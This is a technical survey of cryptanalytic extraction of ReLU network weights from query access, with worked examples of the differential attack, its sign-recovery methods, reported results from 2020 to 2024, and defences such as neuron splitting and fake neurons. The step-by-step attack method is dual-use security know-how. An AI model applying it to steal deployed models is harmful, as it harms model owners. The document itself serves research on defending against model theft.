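# Defences against the cryptanalytic extraction of neural network weights

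## Recovering a network's weights through queries, and what counts as a defence

A trained neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights and takes data, computing and skilled labour. A company that has trained a network often keeps the weights private and sells only the network's predictions. A customer sends an input, such as an image, and the company's server returns a prediction. In cryptanalytic extraction, an attacker sends chosen inputs, collects the answers and computes the weights from them to high precision, much as a cryptanalyst computes a cipher's secret key from chosen messages and their encryptions. Researchers have demonstrated the attack mostly on small networks, under conditions that favour the attacker. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented what they call the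 first defence against it, though earlier proposals for protecting networks from theft by query are also relevant.

### The network and the oracle

Most of this research concerns fully connected ReLU networks. Such a network is a stack of layers. Layer j takes a list of numbers x and computes f_j(x) = A_j x + b_j, where the matrix A_j holds the layer's weights and the list b_j holds its biases. Between layers, every number z passes through the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with k hidden layers is then, in the notation of Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*,

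f = f_(k+1) ∘ σ ∘ f_k ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ f_1,

read from right to left. One row of A_j, with its bias, makes up one neuron. The shorthand 784-32-1 describes a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and one output. It has 784 × 32 + 32 = 25,120 weights, plus 33 biases.

A much smaller case shows everything that matters here. Picture two inputs on the left, two neurons in the middle and one output on the right, with an arrow from each input to each neuron and from each neuron to the output. Each of the six arrows carries a weight. One such network is

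f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + 2 · max(0, x₂ − x₁).

At the input (0, 1) both neurons have the value 1, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. At (2, 1) the second neuron's value is −1, the ReLU replaces it with zero, and the output is 9. As long as neither neuron switches on or off, the output is a linear function of the inputs. The first neuron switches along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. Every input on that line is a critical point of the neuron, and the whole line is its critical hyperplane (for neurons in later layers, the hyperplane is bent). The attack works by measuring how much the slope of the output jumps across such hyperplanes. Here the jump is 3 × (1, 2), a multiple of the first neuron's weights.

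A classifier has one output per class, called a logit, and the logits at full floating-point precision are its raw output. Many services convert the logits z_i into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). Others return only the hard label, the class with the largest logit. Researchers call the deployed network an oracle when an outsider can only send it inputs and see its answers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of answer: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all the scores, and the logits. The raw output leaks the most and the hard label the least (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*). Probabilities at full precision hide very little, because log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j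 lets the attacker recover every logit up to one shared constant. A hard label among ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits per query.

### Copying behaviour and recovering weights

Researchers studied how to learn a network through queries before they worried about theft. Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, considered a learner who may put any input to an oracle, such as a human expert. Baum proved that a learner can use such queries to learn, in polynomial time, networks with a single hidden layer of up to four threshold units, which are neurons that output one of two values. The aim was to train a network with the oracle's cooperation.

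In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced the teacher with a commercial prediction service. Their simplest attack was on logistic regression, a model whose confidence value is 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))). Inverting this function turns each answer into a linear equation in the unknown w and β, so with d inputs, d + 1 queries are enough to solve for both. Against Amazon's service, they extracted a fully matching model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

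Neural networks cannot be recovered by so simple a calculation, and attackers have taken two approaches. In learning-based extraction, the attacker labels inputs with the oracle's answers and trains a substitute network on them. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues needed only 250 queries to train a substitute with 95.8% accuracy, against 97.4% for the target, although their attacker also held the target's 73,257 training images without labels. But the substitute's mistakes differ from the target's. Even when they gave the attacker the target's exact training set, in an experiment on small pictures of clothing, the copy agreed with the target on only about 93.4% of test images and 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. The two networks differ because training involves randomness in the starting weights, the order of the data and even the arithmetic of the graphics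 processor.

Cryptanalytic extraction computes a network's weights directly, without training a copy. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, using logits given as 64-bit numbers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the method to deeper networks and argued that extraction is a problem in cryptanalysis, with the attacker mounting a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher not designed to resist one. Their largest target was a 784-128-1 network for recognising handwritten digits, with 100,480 weights. They extracted it from its raw output in under an hour, using 2^21.5 queries (about three million).

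In learning-based extraction, the owner mainly loses money, because a rival gets a product that does roughly the same job and stops paying for queries. If the attacker recovers the weights, the owner also loses the protection that secrecy gave. The attacker can study the network offline, unobserved, and compute exactly which changes to a message would get it past a spam or abuse filter. Having the weights also makes it easier to reconstruct training data, such as recognisable faces. A substitute helps with these attacks too, but only to the extent that it behaves like the original.

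*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveyed more than 100 papers on model stealing and its prevention, and found that the vast majority of attack papers describe training a substitute model. A defence built to spoil the attacker's training data may do nothing against an attacker who solves equations for the weights, so its success against substitute training should not count as evidence that it prevents weight recovery.

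### When two networks are the same

An attacker working with finite precision never gets a perfect copy, so researchers need a definition of "close enough". Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov call two networks f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the tolerated error and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may exceed ε. For the 784-128-1 network, with every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack reached ε = 2^−26.4, about one hundred-millionth, at δ = 10^−9. The earlier attack on single-layer networks reached only ε = 2^4.8, about 28, on the same architecture.

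The definition needs δ because no attack can extract every network exactly. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks with 3k hidden neurons that return a non-zero answer on only a fraction p^−k of inputs, where p is the number of values one input can take. An attacker needs on the order of p^k queries to find that fraction. With 8-bit pixels and k = 10, this comes to 2^80 queries, which is infeasible. However, a copy that returned zero everywhere would meet the definition above with δ = 10^−9, and would probably serve a thief just as well. The same paper shows that checking whether two networks are exactly equivalent is NP-hard in general, even given both sets of weights, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected.

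Some differences between networks are invisible from outside altogether. Take the two-neuron network again and swap the neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, x₂ − x₁) + 3 · max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1).

This is the same sum in another order. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of the neuron x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 changes its contribution to 0.75 · max(0, 4x₁ + 8x₂ − 4). At (0, 1) this is still 0.75 × 4 = 3. The contribution is the same at every other input too, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c, so an attacker cannot distinguish these versions through queries.

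A negative factor does affect the network's output, because max(0, −z) is positive only where max(0, z) is zero, so reversing a neuron's sign changes which side of its critical hyperplane it is active on. The literature therefore splits the recovery of a neuron into two steps. The attacker first finds the neuron's signature, which is its weights and bias up to an unknown common factor. The second step, called sign recovery, finds the sign of that factor, whose size the attacker doesn't need.

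The attacker's goal is therefore a functionally equivalent network, meaning any network that behaves like the target. A defender gains nothing by shuffling or rescaling neurons, because the result still behaves the same way. For example, 128 neurons can be ordered in 128! ways, and every ordering is as useful to the attacker as the original.

### What the attacker may know and do

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. The usual one in this field is generous to the attacker, who knows the architecture (the number of layers and their widths) and may submit any real numbers as inputs, including ones that no camera could produce. In the basic setting, the oracle returns its complete output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The attacker cannot use side channels, such as the server's timing or a chip's power use, though other researchers have recovered weights this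 way.

Real services are often more restrictive. An image service may accept only whole-number pixel values, and Tramèr and colleagues noted in 2016 that some services transform each input before the model sees it, in ways the customer may not know. But researchers have been relaxing the assumptions one at a time. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), for instance, deals with attackers who do not know the architecture of their target, a convolutional network, which is a type common in image recognition. Learning-based attacks have always depended less on knowing the architecture. According to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), this knowledge raises the fidelity of a substitute but is not always necessary.

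We assume such a strong attacker because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to machine learning. The paper is about adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network err, but the reasoning also applies to extraction. Defenders may keep a secret if they can easily replace it and if queries cannot reveal it. In extraction, the weights correspond to the key, and defenders should presume that the attacker knows everything else, including the training method.

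A defence that holds against a strong attacker also holds against a weaker one with the same aims, but an attack that succeeds with 64-bit logits and a known architecture may fail on a commercial service that offers neither. Every result in this field should therefore be stated with the conditions under which it holds.

### How to judge a defence

A defence can reduce a network's accuracy or increase the computation it needs. In a typical report, Kurian and Aysu found that their defence, which changes how the owner trains the network, moved accuracy by less than 1% in either direction on digit-recognition networks with 8 to 64 neurons per hidden layer. Those networks were between 70% and 91% accurate to begin with, so the effect on a large, highly accurate network remains an open question. A defence that acts only during training adds no computation when the network answers a query, whereas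 extra layers or a monitor on incoming queries add some each time.

A defence's drawbacks must be weighed against the extra queries and computing time it requires of the attacker. In 2016 Google's prediction service charged at least $0.50 per thousand queries, so the three million queries for the 784-128-1 network would have cost about $1,500. A defence that multiplied the number of queries by ten would raise the bill to $15,000, which might deter a student but would not deter a competitor. Cryptographers would ask how the attacker's work grows with the size of the network. If it grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even a moderate-sized network is out of reach. If the defence only multiplies the work by a constant, a patient attacker or a faster computer can make up the difference.

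Experiments seldom settle that question, because they stop at a time limit. Kurian and Aysu ran an existing attack, with access to raw outputs, for 48 hours on each protected network without success. The same attack had taken between 14 minutes and 4 hours on the unprotected networks. The defence therefore slowed this one program, on one cluster, by a factor of at least 12 in the slowest case and about 200 in the quickest. Kurian and Aysu describe fixed time limits as arbitrary and concede that their defence does not improve theoretical security. Comparing timings is also error-prone. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* traces some improvements reported in earlier work to unfair comparisons, for example between networks of different sizes, or between standard benchmarks and networks trained on random data.

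A deeper problem with running an unchanged attack is that it can fail even when the network's answers still contain the information needed to recover the weights. Each step has tolerances that the attack's programmers tuned on ordinary networks, and if one step fails, the whole attack fails. The experimenter recovers no weights and may wrongly conclude that the defence removed the information. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked six small digit-recognition networks protected by Kurian and Aysu's method. They changed only the attack's rule for deciding which measurements belong to the same neuron, and recovery of first-layer signatures from the raw output rose from 0% to 100%. They did not extract the complete networks, but the first layer was the one the method protected.

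In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found that a standard attack failed in all nine runs when they rounded the oracle's outputs to 32 bits. An attack they redesigned for rounded outputs succeeded in all six runs, on networks of 10 and 20 hidden neurons, though they counted any copy with a relative error below one half as a success.

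Both redesigned attacks are adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of it and staying within the threat model. Someone who beats a defence using access outside its threat model has learned something useful but has not broken the defence. Within the threat model, the burden of proof falls on the defender, who is claiming that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

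Even an adaptive attack can be too weak to test a defence properly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen of the published defences against adversarial examples that they examined. In that setting, the attacker already has the weights and wants to fool the network. Almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but researchers proposing such defences commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

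## How the differential attack works, 2020 to 2024

Carlini and colleagues call their 2020 attack differential because it borrows from differential cryptanalysis, where an analyst encrypts two slightly different messages and studies how the difference propagates through the cipher. Here, the attacker sends the network two nearly identical inputs and compares the outputs. This is enough to recover the weights of a linear function f(x) = a·x + b. If e_i is the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, then f(x + e_i) − f(x) = a_i. A ReLU network is linear only within separate regions of its input space, and the slope in each region combines the weights of every active neuron. The attack separates the neurons by working at the borders between regions, where a single neuron switches on or off.

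To deal with several hidden layers, the attacker recovers one layer, removes it, and starts again on what is left. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show most of the steps:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1).

The attacker knows this architecture but none of the nine weights and biases.

### Searching along a line

The attacker picks a straight line through the space of inputs and measures the slope of the output at both ends. Take the line x₂ = 3, with x₁ running from −10 to 2. At x₁ = −10, the output and its slope are both 0. At x₁ = 2, the output is −3 and its slope is 5. The slopes differ, so at least one neuron must switch between them.

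If exactly one neuron switches in the interval, the output consists of two straight pieces that meet where the neuron switches. Here the two end pieces, when extended, meet at x₁ = 2.6, which is outside the interval, so there must be more than one switch. The attacker therefore cuts the interval in half. Between −10 and −4, the pieces meet at x₁ = −7, where the output should be 0, and a query confirms this. Between −4 and 2, they meet at x₁ = 1, where the output should be −8, and a query confirms this too. The attacker now has two critical points, (−7, 3) and (1, 3), one for each neuron.

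Computing the meeting point saves many queries, because two values and two slopes locate it almost exactly, whereas plain halving needs one query for every additional bit of precision. The confirming query can give a false confirmation if several bends happen to line up. Carlini and colleagues considered such cases pathological and did not encounter them in practice. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) added further checks, including the check that rejected 2.6.

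An attacker facing a real target searches for critical points along many random lines, without knowing which neuron, or even which layer, each point belongs to. Some neurons turn up many times before others turn up once, so the attacker needs well over N log N critical points to expect at least two for every neuron in a network of N neurons.

### Measuring both sides of a critical point

At (1, 3) the first neuron's value is 3 − 3 = 0 and the second neuron's value is 8, so the second is active and stays active nearby. The gradient of the output is the list of its slopes in each input direction. On the side where the first neuron is active, the gradient is

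2 · (3, −1) − (1, 2) = (5, −4).

On the other side the first neuron contributes nothing, and the gradient is −(1, 2) = (−1, −2). The second neuron contributes equally to both, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts:

(5, −4) − (−1, −2) = (6, −2) = 2 · (3, −1).

The vector (6, −2) is the first neuron's weight vector, (3, −1), multiplied by 2, the weight that connects the neuron to the output. The attacker sees only this product, but needs only its direction. Dividing the product by its first entry gives the signature in its usual form, (1, −1/3). The neuron's value is zero at its critical point, (1, 3), so 6 · 1 − 2 · 3 + b = 0 and b = 0. The same procedure at (−7, 3) gives the second neuron's direction, (1, 2), and a bias of 1.

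The cancellation works just as well with a thousand other neurons, as long as none of them switches within the attacker's step. If two neurons switched within the same step, the difference would be a sum of their weight vectors, which the attacker could not easily separate.

An oracle returns outputs and not gradients, so the attacker estimates the jump in slope by finite differences. For a small step size ε and a direction Δ,

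[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε = c · |w · Δ|,

where w is the neuron's weight vector and c is its effect on the output. With ε = 0.01, the outputs at (1.01, 3) and (0.99, 3) are −7.95 and −7.99, and f(1, 3) = −8. The formula gives 0.06 / 0.01 = 6. In the second direction the outputs are −8.02 and −7.96, and the result is 2.

The absolute value hides whether the two weights have the same sign, so the attacker takes a third measurement along the diagonal (1, 1). If the signs matched, this measurement would give 6 + 2 = 8. The outputs there are −7.99 and −7.97, which give 6 − 2 = 4, so the signs are opposite. The three measurements took seven queries in total. Measuring one critical point of a network with 784 inputs in the same way takes about 3,100 queries.

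An attacker can learn more from the same number of queries when a network has several outputs. Each output's gradient jumps by a multiple of the same weight vector, so the attacker gets several noisy copies of one signature. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) combined these copies and recovered weights more accurately than from a single output, particularly when the oracle computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

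### Grouping the observations

The attacker repeats the measurement at every critical point and sorts the results by neuron. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same signature, apart from a common factor and small rounding errors. A critical point from a deeper layer gives a result that depends on which neurons are active around it, so it is unlikely to match any other. The attacker keeps the signatures that recur and discards the rest. To find matches, programs count the coordinates on which two signatures agree within a small tolerance. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), the attacker keeps collecting critical points until the number of recurring signatures equals the number of neurons in the layer. This is one reason the attacker has to know the architecture.

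### Recovering signs and removing the layer

The measurements so far don't determine the sign, so the neuron could be 3x₁ − x₂ or −3x₁ + x₂. To find out which, the attacker looks for a step that changes the first neuron but not the second. The direction (2, −1) works, since 1 · 2 + 2 · (−1) = 0. A step to (1.02, 2.99) changes the output from −8 to −7.86. The opposite step, to (0.98, 3.01), leaves it at exactly −8. The neuron must be inactive on that side, where 3x₁ − x₂ is negative, so the correct weights are (3, −1).

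Canales-Martínez and colleagues call this method Freeze. The attacker must be able to control each neuron in the layer separately, so the layer can have no more neurons than the attacker has independent ways of changing the layer's input.

With the signs settled, the attacker can compute the first layer's outputs, h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1), for any input without asking the oracle. In effect this removes the layer. What remains is a network with one layer fewer, whose inputs are h₁ and h₂. In the example only the output layer is left:

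f = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + c.

No ReLU follows the output layer, so every oracle answer is a linear equation in v₁, v₂ and c. At (−7, 3) both hidden values are 0 and the output is 0, so c = 0. At (1, 3) the hidden values are 0 and 8 and the output is −8, so v₂ = −1. At (2, 3), the right-hand end of the original search line, they are 3 and 9 and the output is −3, so v₁ = 2. The attacker had already queried all three points, and the extraction is now complete. In practice the attacker uses more equations than unknowns and solves them by least squares, which minimises the total squared error and so averages out some of the rounding.

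### What changes in deeper layers

Once the attacker has removed the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are the first layer's outputs, which the attacker can no longer change one at a time. Instead, the attacker steps away from a second-layer neuron's critical point in many random directions, calculates how each step changes the first layer's outputs, and solves a system of linear equations for the neuron's weights.

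At a typical point, about half of the first layer's neurons are inactive. They output zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect and the attacker obtains only part of the signature. Suppose one critical point gives (2, 4, ?, 6, ?) and another gives (3, 6, ?, ?, 15). The first two entries are in the ratio 1:2 in both, which suggests that the partial signatures belong to the same neuron, and the attacker merges them into (1, 2, ?, 3, 5). To find the missing entry, the attacker follows the neuron's critical hyperplane until it bends, which happens where an earlier neuron switches. Beyond the bend, a different set of weights takes effect.

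Rounding errors also build up. The small steps limit the first layer's precision to about 20 bits, an error of roughly 10⁻⁶. Carlini and colleagues found that this error grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which can make the third layer impossible to recover. They therefore refine each layer before moving on. The attacker uses the weights recovered so far to predict points where a neuron's value should be exactly zero, corrects each point with a short search on the real oracle, and recalculates the weights from the corrected points. This reduced the relative error from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

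Sign recovery was the most serious obstacle. Freeze works in deeper layers only if each layer is about half as wide as the one before, and most useful networks do not narrow that quickly. The fallback in 2020 was to try every combination of signs for a layer. For each combination, the attacker calculates the layer's outputs at several critical points of one neuron in the next layer. A single set of weights can make that neuron's value zero at all of these points if the combination is right, but almost certainly not if it is wrong. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the width of the layer, but the number of combinations doubles with each neuron. There are about a million combinations for 20 neurons and 2²⁵⁶ for 256, which is too many for any computer to try.

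### Results in 2020

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on small fully connected networks with a single output, under the usual generous threat model with raw outputs.

| Network | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Bound on worst-case output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 | 2^−27.4 |
| 784-128-1 | 1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 | 2^−24.7 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 2 | 210 | 2^16.0 | 2^−38.0 |
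| 80-40-20-1 | 2 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 | 2^−40.4 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 3 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 | 2^−23.4 |

The best-known result is the extraction of a 784-128-1 network, which took roughly 30 queries per weight and had a worst-case error of about 2⁻²⁵ (3 × 10⁻⁸). But this network has only one hidden layer, and that layer is narrower than the input, so the easy method of sign recovery applies. The deeper networks had at most three hidden layers and 4,020 weights. One of them, 10-20-20-1, has a first hidden layer wider than its input. The attack took 2^17.1 queries on this network, on which an earlier method by Rolnick and Körding had failed in ten attempts. In 2020 the attack was precise and needed few queries, but nobody had shown that it worked on a network both wide and deep.

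### Replacing the exhaustive search for signs

At the EUROCRYPT conference in 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues showed how to find the signs in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons and no longer doubles with each one. They used three methods for different parts of a network.

For the first two hidden layers, the attacker finds the neurons' signs by solving a system of equations. The attacker starts from one input, makes as many small changes to it as the layer has neurons, and records how the output responds. Solving the equations gives each neuron's effect on the output near that input. An inactive neuron has exactly zero effect, so the solution shows which neurons are inactive, and this determines all the signs at once. A layer of 256 neurons takes 257 queries.

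In the middle layers the attacker has too little control for this, so the attack uses a statistical method called the neuron wiggle. The attacker steps to each side of a neuron's critical point along the direction of the neuron's signature, which changes that neuron's value as much as possible for the size of the step. On the active side the change passes through to the output, and on the inactive side the ReLU blocks it. The attacker takes the side with the larger output change as the active one.

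In the two-neuron example, a step of 0.01 · (3, −1) from the point (1, 3) changes the output by 0.19, and the opposite step changes it by 0.01. The larger change identifies the active side. The method relies on the target neuron's contribution, here 0.20, being large compared with the other neuron's 0.01. If the first neuron's outgoing weight were 0.05 instead of 2, its contribution would be 0.005 and would partly cancel the other neuron's. The output would then change by 0.005 on the active side and 0.01 on the inactive side, so the attacker would choose the wrong sign. A majority vote over many critical points makes this error less likely, because a middle-layer neuron's effect on the output varies from point to point. Canales-Martínez and colleagues used 200 points per neuron.

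In the last hidden layer, each neuron's outgoing weight is the same at every input, so the vote would give the wrong sign for a neuron with a small outgoing weight, however many points the attacker tried. In the third method, the attacker uses this constancy by measuring each outgoing weight from the jump in slope at a critical point and solving one system of equations for all the signs.

Their main target was a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, ten outputs and about 1.25 million parameters. It classified 52% of test images correctly, which is typical for a fully connected network on this task. The attacker's control shrank quickly with depth. Near a typical input, the attacker could vary the first layer's 256 outputs in about 127 independent directions, but those of the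 fourth and later layers in only 68.

The attack still recovered the signs. The system of equations took 16 seconds for each of the first two layers, and the last-layer method took 189 seconds. The neuron wiggle took an average of 234 seconds per neuron. With one processor core for each of the 256 neurons in a layer, it takes about four minutes per layer, and the whole network takes roughly half an hour. A single core would need almost 17 hours per layer. When the researchers ran the wiggle on all eight layers as a check, it gave the wrong sign for 10 of the 2,048 neurons. The vote was close in all ten cases, and the researchers expected more critical points to correct the errors.

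The half-hour is the time taken to recover only the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had every signature, rather than running the 2020 method to find them. Their experiment removed the exponential step from the attack but did not extract a network with a million parameters.

### Measuring the whole attack

In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), Foerster, Mullins and colleagues combined the 2020 program for signatures with the newer one for signs, and timed both on the same networks with raw outputs in 64-bit precision.

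Sign recovery had become much faster. In the second layer of a 60-30-30-1 network trained on random data, the exhaustive search would have taken an estimated 5.4 million seconds, or about two months, while the neuron wiggle took 6.5 seconds. Foerster and colleagues reduced this to half a second by using 15 critical points per neuron instead of 200, because they found that more points rarely changed the outcome. Recovering the signatures in the same layer took longer, at 41 seconds. Sign recovery had previously looked like the slow step partly because of the software. On a slightly larger network, the original program took 845 seconds to find the signs, but the same algorithm took 20 seconds after Foerster and colleagues rewrote it with a different programming library.

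Finding the signatures was now the slowest step, and it became much harder in deeper layers. In a digit-recognition network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, finding the third layer's signatures took about 19 hours and 44 million queries, while finding its signs took half a second. In a network with eight hidden layers of the same width, the program had recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth when the runs were stopped after 36 hours, even though it had been given all the earlier layers correctly. Longer runs might have recovered more.

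Liu and colleagues later traced the failure to the method itself. In a comparable network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave equations with a unique solution. They repaired the method and recovered almost all the weights of eight-layer networks, though these also had only eight neurons per layer.

The time needed for extraction also depended on the network's training data. According to Foerster and colleagues, the 2020 experiments all used networks trained on random numbers, although Carlini and colleagues describe their largest target as a digit recogniser. Recovering the second layer of a 784-64-64-1 network took a little over two minutes when the network had been trained on random data. When it had been trained on handwritten digits, recovery took eight minutes with one random starting point for the training and 77 minutes with another.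 Networks trained on real data contain many neurons that rarely switch, and the attacker has trouble finding inputs that make them switch.

The 2024 paper's best-known result is the extraction of a whole digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons in 98 minutes, compared with 150 minutes for the earlier programs. The abstract gives the network's size as 16,721 parameters, but a 784-64-64-1 network has 54,465. The first layer took 90 minutes and 5.2 million queries, and the second took 8 minutes and 3.0 million. Each layer was timed separately, on the assumption that the layers before it were correct, and the timings exclude the refinement step that brings the weights to full 64-bit precision. An attacker who had to find and repair mistakes would need longer.

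In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, a single wrong sign in the second layer reduced the copy's agreement with the original to about 95%, and five wrong signs reduced it to between 55% and 68%. Even one wrong sign stops a layer-by-layer attack, because the attacker then calculates the next layer's inputs incorrectly and cannot recover that layer's signatures.

Foerster and colleagues traced most wrong signs to what they call "hard" neurons. These have weights similar to those of other neurons in the same layer, so a wiggle aimed at one also moves the others. The vote became confident and correct when they made a hard neuron's weights less similar to the others, but confident and wrong when they made them more similar. An attacker therefore cannot always rely on a close vote to warn of a wrong sign.

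Their remedy is to try both signs for every doubtful neuron and see which combination lets the next layer's extraction finish without errors. They found no more than ten wrong signs per layer in their digit and CIFAR-10 networks, so an attacker would need at most about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, parallel attempts. They did not build this parallel version, and each attempt would need some queries of its own. A defender could greatly increase the number of attempts needed by giving the network many more doubtful neurons.

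### What the attack needs

Carlini and colleagues tested no defences, but they named three promising ones: detecting an attack in progress, adding noise to the computation, and returning only the predicted class. They wrote that "any of these easily break our presented attack". Attackers have since adapted, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) demonstrates extraction from predicted classes alone, on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons.

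The attack depends on precise outputs because its steps are small. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, a typical wiggle changed the output by about 10⁻⁹. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can resolve differences of around 10⁻¹⁵, but rounding the output to six decimal places would usually hide the change. An attacker can take larger steps, but this risks crossing a second neuron's hyperplane.

Carlini and colleagues considered piecewise linearity their only fundamental assumption. A smooth activation function such as the S-shaped sigmoid has no sharp bend and therefore no critical points to find. However, Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that the attack also works on variants of the ReLU that have a sharp bend, and on softmax probabilities, because the bends remain visible in them.

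The attack's queries look unlike those of ordinary customers. Many are random numbers that form no recognisable image. Others lie along a straight line, or cluster around one point and differ from it by tiny amounts in one direction after another. An attacker may need millions of queries, even for a network with two hidden layers.

| What the attack needs | Why | Defences that target it |
|---|---|---|
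| Precise outputs | The attacker measures very small differences between answers | Rounding, added noise, returning only hard labels |
| Isolated neurons | When several neurons switch within one step, their weights mix; similar neurons also confuse grouping and sign recovery | Training neurons to resemble one another |
| Piecewise linearity | Critical points exist only where the output bends sharply | Smooth activation functions and other unusual network designs |
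| Known architecture | The attacker must know how many neurons to look for and when a layer is complete | Extra neurons and layers that disguise the network's structure |
| Many unusual queries | The search uses arbitrary inputs, long lines and tight clusters of points | Query monitoring, limits or charges on queries, restrictions on what the interface accepts |

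## Adding neurons and layers to hide the network, 2019 to 2021

In the standard attack, the attacker needs to know how many neurons to look for, so an owner might try to obstruct extraction by adding neurons that do no useful work. Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth (2019), in *MIMOSANET*, showed how to add such neurons without changing any of the network's answers. Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, proposed extra layers that change the answers slightly. Neurons that leave every answer unchanged provably cannot stop an attacker who can only query the network. Layers that change the answers might, but nobody appears to have published an attempt to extract a network protected this way.

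### Splitting neurons and adding fake ones

Szentannai and colleagues wanted to protect a network that its owner distributes, for example inside a device. A thief who copies such a network can disguise the theft by adding a little random noise to the weights or training the network a little further, because ordinary networks tolerate small changes. The team therefore made the network fragile, so that almost any change to the weights ruins it. They also published the method at a conference in 2020.

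They begin by splitting neurons. If a neuron's output is N, then N = αN + (1 − α)N for any α between 0 and 1, so two smaller neurons can do the work of one. Take the neuron max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) from the worked example of the attack, whose outgoing weight is 2. With α = 1/4, the two parts are

max(0, 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂) and max(0, 2.25x₁ − 0.75x₂).

Both parts switch on and off together. If their outgoing weights are p and q, they contribute (0.25p + 0.75q) · max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) to the output, so the owner can choose any p and q for which 0.25p + 0.75q = 2.

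A thief would easily spot the obvious choice, p = q = 2. Another choice is p = 3,000,008 and q = −1,000,000. At the input (2, 3), the parts then contribute 2,250,006 and −2,250,000, which add up to 6, exactly what the original neuron contributed. But changing p alone by 1% would move the output by about 22,500. Because of this sensitivity, Szentannai and colleagues look for weights that differ in size by a factor of around a million.

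They find the outgoing weights by solving a system of linear equations for the whole layer, using inputs at which every neuron is active. For the network's outputs to match at all other inputs too, the parts of each neuron must together reproduce that neuron independently of the rest of the layer. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact rule under which the parts share the original neuron's incoming weights and their outgoing weights sum to the original's.

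The fake neurons, which Szentannai and colleagues call deceptive neurons, come in pairs. Both neurons in a pair have the same incoming weights, and the outgoing weights of one are the negatives of the other's. For example, 7 · max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 2) and −7 · max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 2) add up to zero for every input, unless someone changes one neuron's weights. The owner can then split the deceptive neurons as well, which makes the pairs harder to find.

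The team tested the method on a digit-recognition network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and an accuracy of 98.4%. Noise of 5% on the weights reduced the original network's accuracy by at most 0.2%. After the team added between 9 and 72 neurons, noise of less than 1% reduced the accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Accuracy began to fall at a noise level of about 10⁻⁷.

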